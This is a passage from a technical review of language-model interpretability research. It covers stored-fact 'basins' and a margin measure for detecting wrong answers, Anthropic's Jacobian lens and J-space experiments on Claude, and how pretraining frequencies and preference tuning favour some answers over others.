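Both kinds of training used about 100 examples per entity. With 53 templates, each entity appeared in each template only about twice. The difference in recall must come mostly from the variety of the examples, because their number hardly changed.

The formula for training traces suggests a reason. If every example has the same wording, the stored keys contain the entity and the wording together, and nothing in training separates the two. A question worded differently may match these keys too weakly to retrieve the code. When the wording varies, its effects partly cancel across examples, while the entity's contribution builds up. The formula is exact only for a single linear layer, so applying it to a 36-layer model is an analogy.

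Measurements by Liang and colleagues suggest that varied training makes basins wider and shallower, although they describe the basins as deeper. At the output, the correct digit's logit led the runner-up by about 17 after varied training and by about 21 after training on one template. They also added random noise to the embeddings as the model generated each code. Noise with a typical size of 1% of the embedding's length in each coordinate adds up, over 2,048 coordinates, to a vector about 45% as long as the embedding. At that level, the varied adapter made errors about 6% of the time and the single-template one about 91%. The varied adapter therefore tolerated large random changes, much as GPT-2 did in the plateau experiments.

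The loss of context reading is harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the new basins, which they say pull so strongly that they override the prompt. But training also rewarded the model for ignoring the text around the entity's name, because the correct code was never in that text and some templates began with an irrelevant remark about the weather or somebody's car. A model trained this way might learn to disregard the surrounding text whether or not it has basins. Repeating the training with a few examples whose prompts do contain the answer would test this. If the model then read from context and still recalled the codes however the prompt was worded, wide basins would not have caused the loss.

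### When memory and context disagree

In the conflict test, the prompt gave one code for an entity and the adapter had stored another. After training on one template, the model never produced the stored code, even when the researchers told it to use its own knowledge. It produced the prompt's code 99.5% of the time with the query-key adapter and 59% of the time with the feedforward adapter, and otherwise gave neither code. These memories worked only in the trained format, so the stored code may have had little effect in this test even without a conflicting code in the prompt.

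Agreement between the prompt and the adapter could also lower scores. When the prompt contained the code the adapter had stored, the value adapter's score fell from 92% to 53%, while the feedforward adapter's rose from 39% to 63%. The test had only 30 entities, but a 39-point fall is too large to put down to chance. If the prompt and the adapter simply competed to determine the answer, agreement should help, so the value adapter must interfere with reading the prompt in some other way.

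After training on 53 templates, however, the model in this conflict took the first digit from the stored code about 77% of the time, but by the fifth digit the match was close to chance. Its output entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the ten digits, stayed low throughout, so it was as confident in the last digits, which were mostly wrong, as in the first.

Liang and colleagues also compared the activations in these runs with two references, one from ordinary recall and one from the original model reading the prompt. At every layer and every digit, the activations were closer to ordinary recall, which Liang and colleagues interpret as capture by the stored memory. But part of this apparent capture may be an effect of the adapter, because the second reference came from the model with its adapter switched off, and switching an adapter on moves activations whatever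 the prompt contains. Also, if the activations had stayed in the right basin, the model should have produced the right digits.

### Distance to the nearest memory

If stored facts have basins, then a question the model can't answer should leave the activation far from all of them. Liang and colleagues measure this distance and call it the margin. They average the final-layer activations for each stored fact over several wordings to get a centre mᵢ, and for a new question with activation h they calculate

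margin = smallest distance from h to any centre mᵢ

They recorded h just before the first digit of the answer. With the feedforward adapter trained on 53 templates, the average margin was 22 for codes the model had learned and 133 for entities that were not in its training data. For these entities, the model produced made-up five-digit codes, often with an entropy near zero.

They compared margin with output entropy on three sets of questions. These are the AUROC values for separating right answers from wrong ones:

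| Questions | Margin | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 450 about invented codes | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| 196 ordinary facts | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| 817 from TruthfulQA | 0.858 | 0.656 |

The ordinary facts were capitals, official languages and continents, and TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model had no adapter for either set. An entropy threshold strict enough to catch every invented code would have rejected 99.5% of the correct answers, while a margin threshold as strict would have rejected none. This comparison looks more decisive than the AUROC values because it depends only on the most confident wrong answers.

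Entropy fails to detect errors that a model makes confidently. In TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the share of wrong answers that had an entropy below 0.1 rose from 0.3% in a Qwen model with half a billion weights to 21% in one with 14 billion, even though the larger model made far fewer errors. A reliable signal inside the model would therefore be useful, but margin may not measure what the model knows.

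### What margin measures

For the 196 ordinary facts, Liang and colleagues made a centre for each of the 149 questions that the model answered correctly and none for those it got wrong. This would favour margin even if there were no basins. Suppose three wordings of a question gave activations as far apart as those of unrelated questions, at a distance D. Each would still be only 0.58 D from the average of the three, because that average includes it, but 0.82 D from an average of three others. The method also requires knowing in advance which questions the model can answer.

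Question type is also related to whether the model answers correctly. It got 115 of the 120 capitals right, but only 34 of the 76 questions about languages and continents. Predicting that it gets every capital right and every other question wrong would give an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with 0.622 for entropy.

A better test is to build the centres from some facts and apply them to others. With centres made from capitals alone, the AUROC was 0.171 for languages, 0.528 for continents and 0.476 for TruthfulQA, where 0.5 is chance. So a small margin seems to mean that a question resembles one on the list of known facts, not that the model knows the answer. Liang and colleagues had more success with a small network trained to predict margin on capitals. It separated right from wrong answers perfectly for languages, as did entropy, but its AUROC was only 0.620 for continents.

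The invented codes have a similar problem. The trained entities ran from E000000 to E001599, and the unseen entities given as examples start at E002000, so a model could tell the two groups apart by one digit of the name, without using any stored code. Holding out random entities from the trained range would have been a stricter test.

It is also unclear what the adapter was trained on, because one passage in the paper's appendix says the training data contained no examples of refusing to answer and the next describes 1,000. If the model did learn to refuse questions about unknown entities, it is surprising that it still invented codes for them.

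Margin can also fail when a model has clearly stored the facts. After single-template training, the feedforward adapter recalled its codes perfectly in the trained format, but margin separated seen from unseen entities with an AUROC of only 0.434. With 25 entities instead of 1,600, the AUROC was 0.948. Varied training gave 0.993 rather than 0.434, which is good evidence that variety reorganises the activations. But the single-template result also means that a model can store and produce a fact without the compact, well-separated cluster that margin depends on.

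Margin also does poorly on conflict prompts, which contain a contradictory code. The average margin was 102, close to the 133 for unseen entities, although the nearest centre was the entity's own in 96% of cases. No measurement taken before the first digit predicted correctness with an AUROC above 0.75. Liang and colleagues say this supports their theory, since the error develops over several digits. It also fits the simpler view that margin detects unfamiliar prompts, because conflict prompts are unlike anything in the training data.

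### Are the stored facts really fixed points?

Liang and colleagues call their dynamical account "exact, not a metaphor". They reason that each layer maps an activation h to h plus some change, and that the layers together form a repeated process whose fixed points are the stored facts. But the change is a different function at each of the 36 layers, and the process stops after the last one. Each step in their equation is also a generated token rather than a layer, and every new token changes the input.

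The idea also fits badly with feedforward layers acting as key-value memories. Such a memory works by adding something to the activation, so the activation would not be at a fixed point of the sublayer that supplies a code. In a related adapter, the margin's AUROC peaked at 0.973 at layer 29 and fell to 0.728 by the last layer, so the activations evidently don't settle into their clusters and stay there.

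As further support, Liang and colleagues measured how each part of the original model responds to small changes in its input. They split the response into a rotating part and a part that stretches or shrinks, and the second was 25 times larger in the feedforward sublayers than elsewhere. But they squared this quantity, so it doesn't distinguish stretching from shrinking. The result shows where the model can most strongly change the distances between activations, but not whether it pulls the activations together.

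Some models do fit the strict description. *Solve the Loop* (2026) presents language models of up to 770 million weights that compute their output by solving for a fixed point, and they did better than ordinary transformers of the same size on nearly every benchmark. For other models, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) proposes a weaker requirement. It counts a system as an associative memory if it forms basins around data by any means, since there is no reason to expect an ordinary network to descend an energy function, as a Hopfield network does. Liang and colleagues' adapters arguably meet this requirement, because the model kept producing the right code from disturbed inputs in the noise experiment.

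Knowing one random code doesn't help a model learn another, so it has to store each separately. Ordinary sentences, however, share many regularities, and the amount of training data changes what the basins contain. *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (2026) studied models that generate text by repeatedly repairing a corrupted sequence, and measured how many of the original tokens they could restore. With little training data, the basins lay around the training sentences. As the data grew, those basins shrank and basins around unseen sentences expanded, until the two kinds were indistinguishable. If ordinary language models behave similarly, most of their basins would belong to patterns that many texts share, with separate basins only for facts they had to memorise individually.

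## From a represented concept to a spoken word

A concept in a model's activations can determine the model's answer without appearing in the text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found a representation of it in the activations of the middle layers. When they replaced that representation with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

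Here the later layers used the concept to compute something else. A concept can also stay unsaid because, by the last layer, its direction is nearly at right angles to the output vectors of its words, or because other words have higher logits.

### Reading middle layers as words

The oldest way to look for words in a middle layer is the logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It skips the remaining layers and applies the model's last steps directly to the activation. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, give a formula that covers this lens and its successors:

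word probabilities = softmax(W × rescale(Lh + b))

Here h is the activation, W is the output matrix, L is another matrix and b is a fixed vector. In the logit lens, L leaves h unchanged and b is zero. This assumes that a direction has the same meaning in a middle layer as in the last one. The assumption holds fairly well in layers near the end of the model but fails in earlier layers.

Trained lenses, such as the tuned lens, learn L and b so that the result matches the model's final prediction. They therefore predict the answer well but often miss the steps before it. On one prompt, Sonnet 4.5 went from "color" to "Mars" to "red", but the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. (Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of the model's depth.) In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b, which is the same for every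 text.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the words that an activation makes more likely, either immediately or later in the text. They give the activation a tiny push and work out how the final activations change in response. The matrix that records these changes is called a Jacobian. They average it over many texts:

J = average of ∂(final activation at position s) ÷ ∂(activation at position t)

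There is a separate J for each layer. The average runs over all positions t, all positions s from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then reads an activation h as

word probabilities = softmax(W × rescale(Jh))

Each token also has its own direction at each layer, v = Jᵀu, where u is the token's output vector and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes v as the direction in which a small step raises the token's logit fastest, averaged over contexts.

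A two-dimensional example shows how the J-lens differs from the logit lens. Suppose a word's output vector is (0, 1), and the layers after a middle layer on average turn (1, 0) into (0, 2) and (0, 1) into (1, 0). If the middle layer's activation is (1, 0), its dot product with the output vector is 0, so the logit lens gives the word a score of 0. The J-lens first converts the activation to (0, 2), which gives a score of 2. The word's direction in the middle layer is (2, 0), at right angles to its output vector.

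The average has to include later positions because a model often retrieves facts before it needs them. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models, gives the example of Michael Jordan. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next token after "Jordan", but it may well come up a few words later. Nanda points out that J-lenses restricted to a single position do only slightly better than the logit lens in the Global Workspace paper's tests.

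He also explains why a Jacobian might work better than a trained lens. A trained lens learns everything that tends to follow from a concept, including what later layers will compute from it. A tiny push sets off little of this further computation, so the J-lens stays closer to what the activation contains now.

The average may be less representative than it sounds. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that a few pairs of positions account for most of the size of the Jacobians, and proposes discarding the other pairs as noise. But Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough for the lens to beat the other two at finding intermediate steps.

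They tested the lens mainly on Sonnet 4.5, repeated key experiments on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and used Opus 4.6 for some analyses. The lens showed mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and the next token in the last few. The interesting results come from the layers in between, about 38 to 92.

### What counts as the J-space

A vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so combining enough J-lens vectors can produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict J-space to the points reachable by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such point, and the rest of the activation lies outside J-space.

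For example, suppose four tokens have the J-lens vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the limit is one vector. The J-space then consists of the two axes. An activation at (3, 1) has the J-space component (3, 0), leaving a remainder of (0, 1). With a limit of two, the J-space would be the whole plane.

The choice of 25 has some basis in measurement. In the middle layers, vectors added after about the 25th typically improved the fit no more than random directions did. But the number varies between texts, and the researchers call their limit somewhat arbitrary. At this limit, the J-space explains at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would explain.

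### Naming a concept on request

In the first main experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the J-lens showed "Soccer". They then swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in the activations without changing anything else, and the model answered "Rugby".

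It is hardly surprising that vectors chosen for their effect on words affect words. The researchers therefore also made concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the activation before the model's reply to "Tell me about" a concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held only 6–7% of the variance. They repeated the exchange with each part, scaled to the same size, and checked whether the new item reached the model's five most likely answers:

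| What the researchers exchanged | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to depend on the J-space. The 5% fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values in every layer, so that later layers couldn't write the new concept back in. Most of what distinguishes one concept from another in the activations therefore does little to help the model name the concept.

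Another experiment separates being ready to say a word from being about to say it. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report any it detected. They added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the model's activations as it processed the question. The model did not name lightning until the point in its reply where it had to identify the thought. Across 100 concepts, it named the added one in most trials.

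### Concentrating on one thing while writing another

Gurnee and colleagues also asked whether instructions can put a concept into the J-space. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

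Without an instruction, the concept almost never appeared. Mentioning it in the prompt made it appear nearly as often as telling the model to concentrate on it, so the mention itself accounts for much of the model's apparent control. Telling the model not to think about the concept also made little difference. The concept appeared much less often when the prompt described it as irrelevant to the task than when the prompt simply mentioned it, which is the best evidence of control.

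Instructions also seem to affect the J-space more than the rest of the activation. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, the word "python" became much stronger in the lens, but a separate measure of whether the code really was Python, taken outside the J-space, hardly moved. Real Python code moved this measure by several standard deviations.

In the reverse case, a sentence in the past tense moved the measure of tense by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed low in the lens's ranking. The model had represented the tense and could use it to choose the next verb, but it was not disposed to output the word for it.

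### Using a concept to reach an answer

The question in which "spider" was replaced with "ant" was one of 50 with an unspoken intermediate step. Replacing the intermediate concept with another from the same category produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, exchanging intermediate concepts such as "spider" took effect earlier than exchanging answers such as "8", by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the exchange changes the intermediate step rather than changing the answer directly. The "spider" vector might have changed the answer directly if it already contained some of "8", but then both exchanges should work at the same depth.

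Nanda considers a similar explanation for questions about countries. A model could combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" to get "Paris", without first identifying France. He thinks the difference in depth makes this unlikely for Claude. But it remains possible for some prompts in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. When he and two colleagues tried the lens on that model, swapping the answer on those prompts worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept.

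Gurnee and colleagues repeated the inside-and-outside comparison on 90 questions, again using concept vectors made without the lens. The part inside the J-space accounted for about 10–15% of the variance and changed the answer 61% of the time. The part outside changed it 28% of the time, or 6% when the researchers held the J-lens amounts fixed.

A useful internal representation should also work for different questions. The researchers swapped the model's representation of "France" for that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials. It worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with numbers. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the overall number of successes to 101. Swaps mostly failed where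 the original concept was weak in the lens. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its directions for them differ from the J-lens vectors.

### Representations outside the J-space

The clearest evidence that only some tasks rely on J-lens vectors comes from a test that used the same information in several ways. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" throughout the accompanying question. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the passage. The results were similar across eight passages.

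Sometimes the J-space doesn't contain the information at all. Given text with lines of a fixed width, the model broke new lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the model answered "46". Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not affect the line breaks.

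Removing much of the J-space had a similarly uneven effect. At each position, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words the model was likely to produce next. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then supplied the intermediate results.

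These experiments suggest that the J-space mostly holds concepts that the model can name or apply to whatever the prompt asks for, and that grammar and routine text continuation rely on the rest of the activation. But Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

They also found that the weights treat the two kinds of representation differently. In the middle layers, a feedforward sublayer responded up to about ten times as strongly to a J-lens vector as to a random direction. Some attention heads seem to specialise in carrying J-space content between positions. Switching off the top 1% of these heads cut the rate at which the model reported an added concept from 54% to 9%, but changed the predicted next token at only 5% of positions. Switching off the same number of random heads changed the predicted token at 2% of positions.

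### Replication and criticism

The best evidence that the J-lens isn't peculiar to Claude is Nanda's replication on Qwen, which used only 25 prompts to build the lens. Anthropic asked him for the review and gave him an early draft, so he had more help than an outside group would usually get. He reports that several of the experiments worked on Qwen, and he considers the results on intermediate reasoning steps the strongest evidence. He regards the J-lens as a rough way of finding concepts that models use in many computations, and expects it to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. These errors matter more when researchers use the lens's vectors to change an activation, because the change then adds the errors to the model.

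The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects to the paper's larger claims, arguing in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* that the J-space is unfalsifiable as a measure of consciousness. The term "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory that information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists associated with that theory, are more favourable. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they see the results as evidence of something analogous in language models. The experiments on naming and reasoning don't depend on who is right about consciousness.

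Two of Hoel's other objections, which the newsletter *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* summarises, are more directly about words. The first is that the logit lens already shows much of the same structure. Gurnee and colleagues agree, but on questions with an intermediate step, removing a J-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the matching logit-lens direction. The second is that Gurnee and colleagues drew the line between the middle and output layers after seeing the results. They concede this too, and some of the concepts they found in the middle layers may just be early signs of the next word.

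### How the output matrix favours some words

Even a concept that reaches the last layer intact has to raise a word's logit above those of other words. The length of the word's output vector affects how easily this happens. Doubling the length doubles the logit, which makes the word more likely when the activation points towards its vector and less likely when it points away.

In an extreme case, no activation can put a word first. Suppose a vocabulary has five tokens with the output vectors

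(1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0.1, 0.1)

For an activation (a, b), the logits are a, −a, b, −b and 0.1a + 0.1b. The largest of the first four is the larger of |a| and |b|, and the fifth logit is at most 0.2 times that. At (5, 5), the first and third tokens have logits of 5 and the fifth has a logit of 1, which gives it a probability of 0.9%. No activation can raise the fifth token's probability above about 20.3%, barely more than the 20% it has when all the logits are zero.

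The fifth token can't win because its vector is a weighted average of the others: 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1). Its logit is therefore the same weighted average of their logits, which can't exceed the largest of them. The set of all weighted averages of the vectors is called their convex hull. Any token whose vector lies in the convex hull of the others can at best tie for the highest logit. If the fifth vector were ten times as long, at (1, 1), it would lie outside the hull, and the token would win whenever a and b were both positive.

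A token that never ranks first can still appear in the text, unless the program always takes the most likely token. Some models also add a fixed number, or bias, to each token's logit, which can make such a token rank first in some cases. With a bias of 1, the fifth token ranks first at (0.5, 0.5), with a logit of 1.1 against 0.5, but not at (5, 5), where its logit is 2 against 5. A bias stays the same whatever the text is about, so it can make common words more likely even when the model represents no related concept.

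Trapped tokens should be rare in large models, because the space has so many directions in which an output vector can extend further than the others. Suppose a model has 128,000 output vectors of equal length that point in random directions in 4,096 dimensions. An activation pointing along one of them would give that token a logit about 14 times as high as the next-highest. Another token would get a higher logit in that direction only if the vector were less than about 7% as long as the others. Real output vectors aren't random, so this doesn't rule out trapped tokens in a particular model.

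Competition between similar words is probably a more common obstacle. If "sea", "ocean" and "waters" each have a probability of 20%, the concept has 60% in total, but an unrelated word at 25% would still rank first. A concept with many good names can therefore be likely to come up even though none of its words is the model's top choice.

### Concepts that take several tokens

Many concepts have no single-token name, so the model has to produce the first piece of a word before the rest. If "black" has a probability of 2% and "mail" has a probability of 90% after it, "blackmail" has a probability of 1.8%. Producing the first piece is most of the difficulty, and that piece may also belong to other words.

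The J-lens has only one vector per token, so it shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". In preliminary results, Nanda and his colleagues found that when Qwen processed ambiguous sentences, the lens showed single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean". English needs several tokens for the same phrase, so the J-lens might miss the concept in a model with a mainly English vocabulary.

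Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around the limit with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. They averaged the activations at the end of these passages, subtracted the average for the other words, and corrected for correlations between coordinates. Swapping the resulting "Tchaikovsky" vector with the "Beethoven" one changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German", while swapping the J-lens vectors of the first pieces of the two names did not.

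On 126 questions, the template lens detected unspoken concepts about equally well at every length from one to four tokens, while the J-lens did much worse on longer ones. A concept that looks weak in the J-lens may therefore be easy for the model to express in more than one token. However, the template lens is closer to a trained lens and sometimes shows the answer too early.

### Does being ready for words mean having a basin?

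Readiness and basins are different properties by definition. The J-lens identifies directions in which a small push changes later words, whereas a basin is a region in which small pushes change little. In the toy map, a small push to a state near 1 shrinks to about 7% of its size in four steps, while the same push at zero grows about 16-fold. Averaged over starting points spread evenly from −1 to 1, pushes keep about the same size. But if all the starting points lay close to the two attractors, pushes would shrink on average to nearly 7% of their size. A lens built from that average would find little effect, even though it matters a great deal which attractor the state is near.

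A strong basin could therefore make a concept harder for the J-lens to detect. The lens works on ordinary text, so real activations must remain sensitive in some directions even if they sit on plateaus. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens favours directions that behave like leading finite-time Lyapunov modes, the directions in which small differences grow most, or shrink least, over a limited number of steps. Such a direction might well run from one basin to another, but it would be the direction of the stretching between them and would be little guide to the size of either basin.

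One of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments comes close to comparing the two properties. In 40 sentences, they replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions, using 16 pairs of countries. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country as the proportions changed, then switched abruptly to the other, much as in the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found. The switch occurred both inside and outside the J-space, but it was somewhat sharper and developed earlier inside. A sharp border between two concepts therefore doesn't show that the representations on either side are ready to be put into words.

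The experiments on language similarly suggest that the language a model is writing in is partly separate from its readiness to name that language. In Llama, Finlayson and colleagues moved activations from the English basin into the Chinese one, and the next token became Chinese. In Claude, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, which changed the model's answers about the language but not the language it wrote in. The comparison is loose because the models differ and the Claude experiment left the activations of the Spanish passage itself unchanged.

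None of these studies measured the size of a concept's basin and its strength in the J-lens for the same concepts in the same model. The evidence favours treating them as separate properties, but it doesn't settle whether a larger basin makes a model express a concept more readily or less readily, or has no effect.

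## Why training favours some concepts over others

A prompt such as "Name a US state" doesn't favour any particular state, yet a model names some states far more often than others. That preference must come from the model's weights, and training can introduce it at two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of ordinary text, and in doing so learns how often things occur in that text. In preference tuning, developers adjust the model towards answers that people or other models rate highly.

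### Frequencies in the training text

The pretraining loss for each token is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a share p of the texts that begin "Time is like a" continue with "river" and the rest with "thief". If the model gives "river" a probability of q and "thief" the remainder, then

average loss = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The average loss is lowest when the probability the model gives "river" (q) equals the frequency of "river" in the data (p). If p is 60%, the loss is 0.673 when q is 60%, 0.693 when q is 50% and 0.984 when q is 90%. Pretraining therefore penalises a model that is too sure of the more common answer and pushes it to match the frequencies in the data.

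Training teaches a model how often each word follows a given text. After "The river that flows through Vienna is the", nearly every text continues with "Danube", regardless of how often English writers mention the Thames. When a prompt contains little information, the frequencies of possible next words are closer to those in the training text as a whole, which gives common concepts an advantage. A bias on the logits can produce this advantage, so it doesn't require a basin of attraction.

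An experiment in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) provides evidence that the frequency of a phrasing in training text affects how strongly models avoid its alternatives. English speakers say "explain the problem to me" and avoid "explain me the problem", possibly because they keep hearing the first form where the second could have been used. When the researchers fine-tuned language models on text with more of the conventional forms, the models avoided the alternatives more strongly.

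### How often a fact has to appear

Frequency is also related to how a model represents facts internally. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 24 kinds of fact, such as the capitals of countries. For each kind, they looked for a single linear map from the subject's activation in a middle layer to the final activation, from which the model predicts the answer:

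final activation ≈ W × subject activation + b

For "Miles Davis plays the", the map should give "trumpet", and with the same W and b it should give "guitar" for "Cat Stevens". W is an average Jacobian, like the matrix in the J-lens, but averaged over only eight examples of one relation.

The researchers tested each map by using it to edit activations. A good map shows how to change the activation for "Miles Davis" so that the model answers "guitar". They called a relation nearly perfectly linear if more than 90% of these edits worked.

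In OLMo-7B, relations consistently reached this level once their subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The figure was about 2,000 in GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, and about 4,000 in OLMo-1B. The success of the edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together, compared with 0.66 for how often the subject appeared and 0.59 for the object.

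Merullo and colleagues repeated the measurements on the OLMo models at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Relations that passed the threshold were very likely to be linear even at the earliest point. This makes it unlikely that linear maps appear only because the model improves overall.

The thresholds are averages over all the facts in a relation, so they don't mean that a model needs 1,000 examples to learn one fact. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt contained five worked examples. Only 44% of the edits worked, so a model can express a rare fact without representing it in this linear way. The researchers counted occurrences but didn't change them, and relations such as a country's largest city may be easier to represent for reasons other than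 frequency.

They also used how well the linear maps worked to estimate how often a term had appeared in the training text. They fitted a statistical model to OLMo-7B and applied it to GPT-J. For objects such as "The Beatles", 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% when using only GPT-J's probabilities and accuracy, and 31% when always guessing the average. When they fitted the statistical model to GPT-J and applied it to OLMo, the linear maps gave only 49%, against 41% for both alternatives.

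Individual estimates can be far off. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. Estimates of how often a subject and object appeared together were hardly better than guessing the average, even though that count had the strongest correlation with linearity. The correlation is across whole relations, whereas the estimates are for single facts.

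Concepts that are easier to read linearly from a model's activations also tend to be easier to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored 24 families of concepts by how well a linear method could read them from activations in a form aligned with the model's output. In five models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Scores from Google's Gemma predicted the effects in Llama 8B almost as well as Llama's own scores did.

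The two results together don't show that frequent concepts are easier to steer. The studies used different concepts and different measures of linearity, and a common cause, such as a concept's simplicity, could produce both correlations. The steering result also depends on how well a concept's direction agrees with the output vectors of its words, which is separate from the size of its basin.

### How ratings sharpen a preference

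After pretraining, developers usually train a model first on example answers and then on preferences. In the classic form of preference tuning, people compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to produce answers that this second model scores highly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they favour familiar text even when it is no better. They write the reward for an answer as

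reward = true quality + α × ln(base probability)

where the base probability is the one the pretrained model gives to the answer, and α is the strength of the bias.

Tuning maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help. This requires

reward − β × ln(tuned probability ÷ base probability)

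to be the same for every answer. It follows that the tuned probability is proportional to the base probability times e^(reward ÷ β). Putting in the biased reward gives

tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × e^(true quality ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

If two answers are equally good, only the first factor matters. Suppose the base model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and γ is 3. The cubes are 0.216 and 0.064, so the tuned model gives them 77% and 23%. Rare answers lose the largest proportion of their probability. If the base model gives three equally good answers 60%, 39% and 1%, the last one falls to about 0.0004%.

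For single-token answers, raising probabilities to the power of 3 is the same as multiplying all their logits by 3. This can leave the concepts behind the answers unchanged, so sharpening doesn't require any change in basins.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but people still tended to rate the more probable one as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities.

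But equally correct answers can differ in quality. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which improbable text was often defective, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for clearer answers.

The measured α is also hard to use in the formula, because the researchers used average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. With an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, γ would be 6.7, and an answer's probability would rise from 60% to 94%. But for an answer of 100 tokens, a bias of 0.57 per unit of average log-probability is only 0.0057 per unit of total log-probability. γ would then be about 1.06, and the probability would rise only to 61%. The data support a bias in the predicted direction but don't show that it is strong enough to cause the sameness people see in chatbots.

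A test on Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion weights, also suggests that preferences are only part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues measured how much its poems differed from one another, with 100% as the maximum. The base model scored 45.4%. Training on example answers reduced this to 20.8%, and preference tuning then reduced it to 10.8%. More than two thirds of the fall therefore came before preference tuning, although the example answers may also have been typical ones.

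Tuning doesn't seem to erase the other answers. When the researchers asked for five poems with a probability for each, diversity stayed at around 30% after tuning. When they asked models for one US state at a time, California and Texas dominated. But when they asked Claude Sonnet 4 to give probabilities for all 50 states, its averaged answers were close to how often each state occurs in a large collection of web text, though Claude could have estimated these frequencies from the states' populations. The method may not depend on the stated probabilities, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that simply asking for all the answers does about as well.

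### How similar are different models?

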